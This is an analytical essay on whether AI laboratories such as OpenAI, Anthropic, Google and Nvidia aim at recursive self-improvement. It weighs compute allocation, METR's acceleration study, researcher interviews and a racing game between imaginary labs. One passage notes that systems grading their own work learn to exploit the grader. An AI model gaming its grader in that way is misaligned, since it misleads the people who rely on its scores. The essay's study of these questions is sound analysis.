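A choice is good evidence of an aim if organisations with that aim are much more likely to make it than organisations without it. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary AI laboratory, orders $10 billion worth of chips. Perhaps nine in ten laboratories that seek superintelligence would place such an order if they could afford it, but so would eight in ten that only want to sell chatbots and coding tools. An observer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the chance that Larkfield seeks superintelligence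 only from 50% to 53%.

Now suppose Larkfield trains its best model yet, turns away customers who would pay for it, and uses it only to design the next model. If six in ten superintelligence-seekers would do that and only one in ten ordinary software businesses, the observer should raise the probability that Larkfield is seeking superintelligence from 50% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real companies. Meta's new data centres, for example, could serve its existing business if superintelligence came late, so building them is only weak evidence of which outcome Meta is planning for.

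How a company uses its chips after delivery is more informative, because chips that serve customers cannot do research at the same time. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and this trade-off came up in ten of the interviews. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is right, even a company that cares only about profit would give a lot of its computing power to automated research, because it would sacrifice little by doing so.

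Anthropic has held back models that it could have sold. In the summer of 2026 it had an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's own researchers. Its predecessors Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had scored 54.8% and 50.3%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several plausible reasons for not releasing it. Model 2 might have been too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or Anthropic might have worried that releasing it would speed up other developers. Only some of these reasons would suggest that Anthropic wants self-improving AI.

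### How much of the research loop AI performs

Of the things companies do, automating AI research comes closest to an attempt at recursive self-improvement (RSI), but their programmes vary a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts them partly by how much of the improvement loop runs without people, and separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI. A model that practises on mathematics problems with known answers is at the bounded end. Such training works well only when a computer can check the answers, and systems that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader.

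Any company that wants a better coding assistant will have its models practise in this way, so this training is weak evidence that a company wants recursive self-improvement. Paying for an AI that designs and trains its successor would be much stronger evidence.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI wrote most of the new code at several leading laboratories, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. They also found that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas.

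The figure for computing power would be especially useful for inferring a company's aims, because somebody had to divert that power from another use. Without such figures, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

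### OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal. The company used "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

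The company supported this with measurements from its research organisation. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas until June they had run for less time than people worked. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown a lot.

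OpenAI counted how long its agents ran, not how much they achieved, so an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, was therefore too generous in describing the agents as producing more than three days of research output for each human day.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, notably monitoring training runs and giving technical help. One team had stopped holding office hours because so few researchers still needed human help with their experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' work. People had stepped in at least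 once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Much of this could be a by-product of better coding tools. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, and any software company with a good coding agent would let its own staff use it. OpenAI's researchers would probably use Codex heavily whether or not the company wanted AI that improves itself.

The 2028 deadline is much harder to explain as a by-product. OpenAI wrote that the automated researcher should advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements", and that progress towards "aligned RSI" was important for its mission. An AI that improves the methods people use to build better AI is taking part in RSI under supervision. This official statement confirms what Altman's remarks suggested, that OpenAI is at step 2 judging by what it says. The deadlines and measurements support step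 3.

OpenAI presents the automated researcher as a way to make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and provide defences against dangerous systems. It says these benefits do not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. By Bratman's tests, a company that wanted only the benefits would be content in 2028 with a useful automated researcher, even if it did not bring the next model any sooner.

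One episode shows how hard it is to interpret chip use. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the processors allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%. Work on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI obeyed its own restriction, but its total use of chips for this kind of research hardly changed. An observer would have needed both the total and the Astra figures to see the restriction and how little it reduced OpenAI's research overall.

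### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work is less precisely defined than completing a task, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

An older measure is how much code each engineer produces. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

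Anthropic's use of Claude for research probably began as a by-product of selling it as a coding tool, which the company's own engineers used as it got better. But a by-product can become a means once managers plan around it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had invited an outside study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Its leaders therefore knew roughly how their use of Claude was affecting the pace of research, and they continued. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the company could fall behind without such methods. Together, the statement and the warning suggest that Anthropic treats self-improvement as a means of staying competitive. There is much less evidence that it wants self-improvement as an end.

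### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose calculations were relevant to the safety threshold in Anthropic's filing, carried out the outside study. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

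Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews left out particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

METR's main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests into one measure of ability. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old pace. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October helped raise the estimate above Anthropic's own earlier figure.

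| Estimate | What it measures | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | How much faster Anthropic's test index has risen since October 2025 | METR |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | How much faster models are improving at well-specified tasks, judging from all the evidence | METR |
| 1.7 times | The acceleration without the newest internal models | Anthropic, in its report on the model Haiku 5.5 |
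| 1.4 times | The acceleration in test scores if one large model was a one-off jump | Toby Ord, a philosopher |
| About 12 times | How much more productive employees felt with the best internal model | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |

The last figure measures something different from the others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the research process twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go only about twice as fast. The unchanged part could easily include waiting for a training run to finish.

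METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from using AI in research. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

The timing fits this explanation. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the acceleration seems to begin around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but is unlikely to have sustained it for a year. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

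Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump lowers the estimate to 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the evidence Anthropic had let METR publish, and that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence. This is a fair reply, but readers who accept it have to trust evidence they cannot see.

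There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's speed-up is smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones, so some of it may have been catching up. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The tests also cover tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. However, METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, tests and models, and almost every version still gave a pace around twice the old one. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

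The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes McCandlish defending the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

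Anthropic's redactions are evidence against its wanting a singularity as soon as possible, whoever causes it, because an organisation with that aim would have a reason to publish the roadmap. Yudkowsky's first plan for a seed AI relied on open-source software for much the same reason. The redactions are what one would expect both of a company that wants to stay ahead and of one that fears an industry-wide acceleration.

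The speed-up METR measured doesn't show what the company intended. A company could have doubled its pace by accident, just by giving its engineers a good coding tool, without ever thinking about recursive self-improvement. One devoted to starting an intelligence explosion could have shown no speed-up. Anthropic's filing had already shown that its leaders foresaw an acceleration. METR's study gave them an outside estimate that their own AI is the main cause, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

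### Google and Discovery Loop

Google's leaders, including Pichai when speaking to investors, have talked about recursive self-improvement (RSI) mainly as a way to release better models sooner, rather than as a goal in itself. Alphabet says that AI generates half of the new code at Google, which would be unsurprising at any large software company that sells AI.

Researchers at Google DeepMind are more cautious than Pichai. Genewein and colleagues think weak improvement loops, with people still involved, are arguably already running. They do not know whether these loops will matter much after AGI. Self-improvement might stall because testing cannot keep up with it, or the resources needed to continue might grow explosively. Chip production and other physical work would also slow it.

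Alphabet has invested in companies with more definite plans. Its venture capital firm, GV, co-led the funding of Recursive Superintelligence, whose stated aim is self-improving AI, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. Alphabet itself invested in Discovery Loop, a start-up founded in August 2026 by Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who built many of Google's most important systems. These investments show that Alphabet thinks automated AI research might be profitable. They are weaker evidence that it wants RSI, because venture investors back many projects and expect most to fail.

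In December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of its 43 people. Dean wrote that the money would pay for the team and for rapid work on AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean also wrote that the company was already running experiments on the scale of much larger organisations.

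Discovery Loop wants AI to perform the whole cycle of scientific research: proposing experiments, running them, studying the results and trying again, with thousands of experiments running in parallel. The company will begin with machine learning research and says it will "act as our own first customer", using the results to improve its own technology before it expands into other fields. Later targets include better medicines, cheap solar power and clean water. *Discovery Loop*, by Radical Ventures, one of the company's lead investors, describes an AI that learns from each result and "iterates recursively".

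Self-improvement is clearly part of this plan. It cannot be a by-product, because the company has put it first and has no established product. As at Recursive, it is a means to discoveries in other sciences. But Discovery Loop's mission statement mentions neither superintelligence nor RSI, and the plan could succeed with AI that improved its own tools for a while and then levelled off. That places the company at step 3. Its founders' aims would look different if they kept postponing work on medicine and solar power to improve their system after it was good enough for both.

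Geoffrey Hinton is one of more than 200 individual investors in Discovery Loop, though three months earlier he had joined other researchers in warning about an intelligence explosion. His investment doesn't prove that he wants one. He may believe that careful people should do this work, or he may simply admire the founders.

### What researchers say about their leaders

Budgets seldom show why an organisation made a decision, but employees may have heard the reasons. Field and colleagues approached 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. They found the participants through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

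The 14 main questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, whether companies would sell research-capable models or keep them, and what risks and rules participants foresaw. One question especially relevant to companies' aims was whether colleagues talked regularly about automated AI research, with follow-ups on whether they treated it as a thought experiment or as serious planning.

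Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the conversations included some doubt about explosive growth. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and four expected a public release.

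All the participants from leading companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement and that the company encouraged these discussions. One said that leaders themselves raised worries about recursive improvement and asked staff to think about them. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, adds that such discussions regularly reach lead researchers and chief executives at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and names Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

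This makes it very hard to place these companies at step 5, among organisations that contribute to a singularity without foreseeing it. It is weaker evidence of what their leaders want, because the employee who praised their openness was describing worries, and a company that wanted to avoid RSI would also need to discuss it. Academics, by contrast, said that raising the subject could damage a career.

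Some participants said that aims differed within the same company. A start-up founder thought many researchers cared mainly about superintelligence, while the laboratories employing them had to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors rising revenue. If so, the same automated research programme may appeal both to staff who want superintelligence and to investors who want sales. A Chinese professor said that AI companies in China are "very application oriented" and just want to make money. This is one outsider's impression, and it does not fit well with Alibaba's talk of self-improving superintelligence.

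The sample of 25 is small and not random. People who agree to discuss an intelligence explosion for an hour probably take the idea more seriously than those who ignore the invitation. Ten participants came through personal networks, including a training programme for AI safety researchers. But participants were anonymous and had little to gain by flattering their employers, so their agreement that leaders discuss recursive self-improvement is credible.

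### OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team's plan was a form of automated AI research. It would build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it.

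Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The same month, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The promise covered a share of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, not those it bought later, and the company could spread that share over four years. OpenAI could therefore have given the team little at first without strictly breaking the promise. But the team lasted only ten months, and its leader's complaint matches the anonymous accounts.

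ChatGPT had become very popular by then, and running it required the same chips as safety research. When the two competed for chips, OpenAI's managers seem to have put products first. In Perrow's terms, safety research was an official goal and growth was the operative one. This choice does not show that OpenAI wanted an uncontrolled superintelligence, because a company that put revenue first would have made it too, as would one racing to build superintelligence before its rivals.

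Still, the episode is a reason to look for figures behind OpenAI's current argument that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, since the same system could spend nearly all its time making models more capable. The share of computing power OpenAI gives the system for alignment, and whether the company maintains that share during the next chip shortage, will be better evidence of its priorities than the argument is.

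## Contributing to a singularity without aiming at one

If a singularity comes, organisations that never tried to cause one will have contributed a great deal to it. People who designed graphics chips, taught programming or campaigned against reckless AI development have all made advanced AI easier to build. They differ mainly in how much of this effect they could foresee.

### Why purposeful action has unexpected results

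In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which gave five reasons why purposeful actions have results people did not expect. The first is ignorance of something that matters, often because finding out would take too much time or effort. The second is error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third is wanting an immediate result so badly that one never considers the later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest".

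Values can have the same effect when people act on them regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestants whose hard work and thrift made them rich, and whose wealth then weakened that discipline. Lastly, a public prediction can change the events it describes. Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer helped inspire trade unions, which made the forecast less accurate.

Merton originally wrote of "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers, and eventually Merton himself, used "unintended" as if it meant the same. This hides the difference between side effects that people foresee and accept (step 4 of the five-step scale) and those they don't foresee (step 5).

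### Chips made for games

Nvidia's chips now train most leading AI models, but Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded the company in 1993 to make 3D graphics chips for computer games. An early board member recalls in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Nvidia* (2023) that the market for such chips was then worth nothing and that PC gamers were teenagers.

Graphics chips suited AI because drawing a scene and running a neural network need similar arithmetic. To show an object from a new angle, a graphics chip multiplies the coordinates of each corner by a grid of numbers called a matrix. It can process many corners at once because none depends on the others. A neural network multiplies its inputs by much larger matrices, and a graphics chip can do many of those multiplications at once too, far more than an ordinary processor can.

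*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, a history by two Nvidia scientists and a former colleague (Dally, Keckler and Kirk), describes most of the steps in the GPU's path from games to AI.

| Date | Step | Purpose at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nvidia releases the GeForce 256, the first chip sold as a graphics processing unit (GPU) | Games |
| 2001–2002 | Nvidia lets programmers change how its chips calculate shapes and shading | More elaborate games |
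| 2005 | Outside researchers run small neural networks on graphics chips | Machine learning research |
| 2006 | Nvidia launches CUDA, a system for programming its chips to do other calculations | Science and general computing |
| 2012 | University of Toronto researchers train AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two GeForce chips | Winning an image-recognition contest |
| 2014 | Nvidia engineers publish a paper on cuDNN, a library of fast routines for neural networks | Deep learning |
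| 2017 | Nvidia's Volta chips include circuits built for neural networks | Deep learning |

People outside Nvidia made the connection with AI. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) describes the gains in 2005 as modest, and programmers had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing triangles. CUDA removed that obstacle, but the early uses that Huang lists in the podcast include molecular dynamics, seismic processing and medical scans. In about 2008, students of the computer scientist Andrew Ng at Stanford began to train neural networks on the chips. Training ran 10 or even 100 times faster on a server that one of them had helped to build in a dorm room.

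*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes neural networks as an "entirely unimagined use case" for graphics chips. The main algorithms existed by 1989, and researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed hardware able to do many things at once. Several groups built special chips for them, but the projects failed because they had too few customers. Games provided enough customers for graphics chips, and according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), competition in the huge games market drove down their price. A teenager who bought a GeForce card in 2004 therefore helped to pay for deep learning, and is a very clear example of step 5.

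Nvidia began to design for AI soon after AlexNet's victory in 2012. Fortune (2024) reports that Huang decided to build a supercomputer for AI after Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, showed him the network. An Nvidia vice-president quoted by Digital Trends recalled that Huang announced the change in an email one Friday evening and "by Monday morning, we were an AI company".

The chips took longer to change. In 2016 Nvidia's Pascal chips gained a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that is accurate enough for most neural networks. Its 2017 Volta chips could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add the result to a third in a single instruction. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop, so Nvidia's engineers were probably designing for AI by 2013 or 2014.

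From then on, Nvidia meant to help deep learning succeed, but that does not mean anyone there expected a singularity. The best-known networks of the time labelled photographs, and the board worried mainly that a market for AI chips might never appear.

### What Nvidia can foresee now

Data centres have since become Nvidia's main business, bringing in about 93% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Axios (2026) describes Nvidia as a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman has called OpenAI a superintelligence research company, and Anthropic has told investors that its research is accelerating.

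Huang disagreed with them about where this was leading. "It is made up that there's going to be a singularity," he said in a July 2026 interview quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reports that he had earlier said no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a "god AI" and that he did not want one to exist. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Huang resigned as chief executive in November.

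Nvidia knows it is helping customers who are trying to build superintelligence. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to supply OpenAI with at least 10 gigawatts of computing systems. OpenAI (2025) said these would train and run new models "on the path to deploying superintelligence", and Nvidia used the same wording with its own investors.

Nvidia can know the goal its customers have announced without foreseeing that they will reach it, since it may think they are deluded. If Huang meant what he said, he did not foresee a singularity.

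Huang's disbelief may not have been complete. He had a commercial reason to express it, because talk of a dangerous singularity encourages governments to restrict AI, which could cost Nvidia sales. In the 2023 podcast, he also said that computing was improving a million times every ten years, because advances in chips, systems, algorithms and AI were compounding. That is a doubling about every six months. He concluded that problems that once looked thirty years away might take five. This is much like Kurzweil's accelerating change, so Huang seems to have doubted the singularity itself more than the acceleration that is supposed to lead to it.

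American courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That idea does not fit Huang well, because he discussed the singularity publicly and disagreed with it.

Conspiracy law is a better comparison, because courts have had to decide when a supplier shares a customer's aim. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged bulk orders with discounts. Building AI is legal, but the contrast between the two cases is still useful. A supplier might come to share a customer's aim by promoting the project or taking a stake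 in it, but not merely by filling orders.

Nvidia said in the 2025 letter that it intended to take such a stake, investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The letter was not a final contract. The stake would show that Nvidia wanted OpenAI to prosper, but OpenAI could make its investors a lot of money by selling subscriptions, without a singularity.

Nvidia is therefore at step 4 if the result being considered is a serious attempt at superintelligence. If the result is a singularity, Nvidia appears to be at step 5, based on Huang's statements, unless other people in charge took the customers' forecasts seriously, as the directors of the imaginary Hallam Semiconductor did.

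### Methods that any laboratory can use

Nvidia's chips would have been of little use for AI without methods that universities had published. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) records that code by Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, then at the University of Toronto, was the industry standard for several years. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) traces modern deep learning software back to Theano, a free program from the University of Montreal, and describes ChatGPT as a product of a model trained with PyTorch, a free program from Meta.

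Companies and universities also improved each other's work. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) made Caffe, a free program from the University of California, Berkeley, run 36% faster on a standard model. One of the paper's researchers worked at Berkeley. Nvidia paid for centres at many universities to teach CUDA, and its chief scientist helped to design a course at the University of Illinois. The universities presumably wanted well-trained graduates, and Nvidia wanted people who knew how to use its chips.

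Once a method is public, nobody can restrict it to careful users. A professor who publishes a way to train networks in half the time makes it available to both a children's hospital and Recursive Superintelligence. Such uses are easier to foresee now than in 1989, when hardly anyone could have guessed what image-recognition networks would lead to. In 2026 several companies openly say that they are building self-improving AI, so a researcher who publishes a faster training method can expect them to read it.

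Yoshua Bengio, whose group developed Theano, was among the researchers who warned about an intelligence explosion in September 2026. The relevant question is what people expected when they released the work, and his later fears do not mean he foresaw the danger when Theano came out.

Researchers can reply that someone else would soon have published the same idea, and that open methods let outsiders check what the big laboratories claim. The first point makes each contribution smaller and the second may justify it, but researchers still foresee the contribution. Some people inside the laboratories clearly think publication matters, since Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details could have given other developers a roadmap.

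Nvidia may soon play a larger part in open AI too. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Its stated aim is to make AI more open and accessible. Wider access would also give more people a reason to use Nvidia's chips.

### Warnings that attracted builders

Groups that worried about AI may have brought it closer by persuading capable people that it was possible. The most often cited example is the Singularity Institute, which by 2010 had moved from trying to hasten a singularity to studying how to make one safe.

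Timelines records that the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of donations to the Institute in the winter of 2005–2006 and then joined its board of advisers. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were starting DeepMind. Hassabis has told interviewers that they went to the Institute's annual Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August hoping to reach Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis caught his attention by talking about chess instead of the company. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

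This first-hand account supports the claim that the Institute helped DeepMind get funding, since the Institute's conference brought the founders and the investor together. Other accounts add that Yudkowsky made the introduction. The Institute's Canadian branch had already awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for his academic work. None of this proves that DeepMind would have failed without the Institute. Hassabis was a successful games designer and neuroscientist who might have found another investor, though few were interested in AGI then.

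In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but not about DeepMind's first investment. Records from 2015 partly support him. In blog posts early that year, he recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which covers many of Yudkowsky's concerns, and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, for reading a draft. But in emails to Musk a few months later, he gave a different reason for starting a laboratory. He wanted someone other than Google, which had already bought DeepMind, to build AGI first. The two explanations are compatible, because people have to think AGI is possible before they worry about who will own it.

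The tweet was hardly neutral, since Yudkowsky was accusing companies like OpenAI of endangering everyone, and crediting him with their progress was an effective way to tease him. "More than anyone else" is also hard to believe. AlexNet had no known connection with the Institute, and the people who built it and the chips it ran on have a stronger claim to the credit.

Still, the episode resembles Merton's case of a prediction that changes events. Anyone who warns that superintelligence would be the most powerful technology in history also tells ambitious people that it is worth having. The Institute could not claim complete ignorance, because few groups had thought about the dangers of AI for longer, and it ran the Summit partly to interest people like Thiel. It seems to have underestimated how many of those people would try to build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

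The pattern continued after DeepMind. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and in 2021 several of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, partly because of concerns about safety. Both groups wanted AI to be developed by more careful people, but they also added to the competition.

### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil's explanation of progress, the "law of accelerating returns", does not require anyone to want a singularity. In a 2001 essay he expressed it as a simple model. Let *W* be the world's useful knowledge and *V* the speed of its computers. Knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly:

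$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = W_0\,e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

Knowledge grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Kurzweil then added that better computers attract more spending, which also grows exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge rises with this spending, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

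The people in this model can have ordinary motives. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and Hooker writes that Moore was motivated by the thought that this would sell more chips. Thousands of engineers then worked to keep the trend going, most of them to improve next year's product.

The model is weak because it treats *c*₂, the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing produces, as constant. Thorstad describes a fall in the productivity of semiconductor research, which suggests that progress gets harder, so that somebody has to decide to spend more to continue the trend. The history of neural networks also shows that a useful idea can precede suitable hardware by decades.

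When the hardware did arrive, its rapid improvement was largely deliberate. Dally and colleagues report that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run trained networks rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020, and they attribute this mostly to number formats and instructions that engineers had added for deep learning. Kurzweil's law may describe the total effect of many separate decisions, but people still had to make them. If a singularity arrived in this way, it would be the work of many people, only some of whom knew they were contributing to one.

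### When each company would prefer to slow down

Competition could also produce a singularity that none of the competitors wanted. Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary laboratory, has one serious rival, Brackley. Each can slow its research or race ahead. Below, each board scores the possible results from 0 to 10, counting profit, influence and safety together, with Larkfield's score first.

| | Brackley slows | Brackley races |
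|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield slows** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **Larkfield races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Brackley slows, Larkfield gets 8 by slowing and 10 by racing. If Brackley races, Larkfield gets 1 by slowing and 4 by racing. Racing is better for Larkfield in both cases, and Brackley's board reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 4, although each would get 8 if both slowed.

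A law could change the result by penalising racing. If the penalty were worth 4 points, a company that raced alone would get 6 instead of 10, and two racing companies would get 0 each. Slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Companies in this position have good reason to ask governments for rules that bind everyone.

The result also changes if the boards are more frightened of the technology. Suppose they think that winning the race could end in disaster, so that racing alone is worth only 6 even without a penalty. Larkfield now prefers to slow if Brackley slows, and to race if Brackley races. If *p* is the probability that Brackley will slow, Larkfield does better by slowing when

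$$8p + 1(1-p) > 6p + 4(1-p)$$

which is true when *p* is greater than 0.6. In this version, Larkfield needs to be more than 60% confident in its rival. Inspections could provide that confidence without any penalty, whereas in the first version Larkfield would use the news that Brackley had slowed to get ahead.

The leaders who called for pacing in 2026 talked as if they were in the second situation. One test is whether a company keeps to an agreed slowdown when it has good evidence that its rivals are too. If it speeds up, it probably valued winning more than it admitted.

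The table leaves out suppliers, some of which may prefer the faster pace. Nvidia can sell chips to both companies and probably sells the most when neither slows down. Standart's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030* (2026) reports that in September Huang opposed calls for a slowdown, wanted the industry to develop at maximum speed and saw no need for new AI laws.

Critics of the competition argument reply that knowingly taking part in a race is a choice. Larkfield's directors can slow down while Brackley races. They would get 1 instead of 4, but people sometimes accept a large loss to avoid doing something they think is wrong. The scores also depend on what the directors care about. If they cared less about market share and more about the danger, they might value a race at 0, and would then prefer to slow down and get 1.

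The reply is strongest against companies that joined late. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the competition before they entered it, and by entering they gave everyone else another rival to worry about. They can answer that a race is safer with a careful competitor in it. That may be true, but by justifying their decision to take part, they accept that it was a choice.

If a company publicly describes the race, stays in it and expects it to lead to a singularity, it cannot be at step 5. It is at step 4 if it only accepts that result, and at step 3 if it automates AI research to keep up, even reluctantly.
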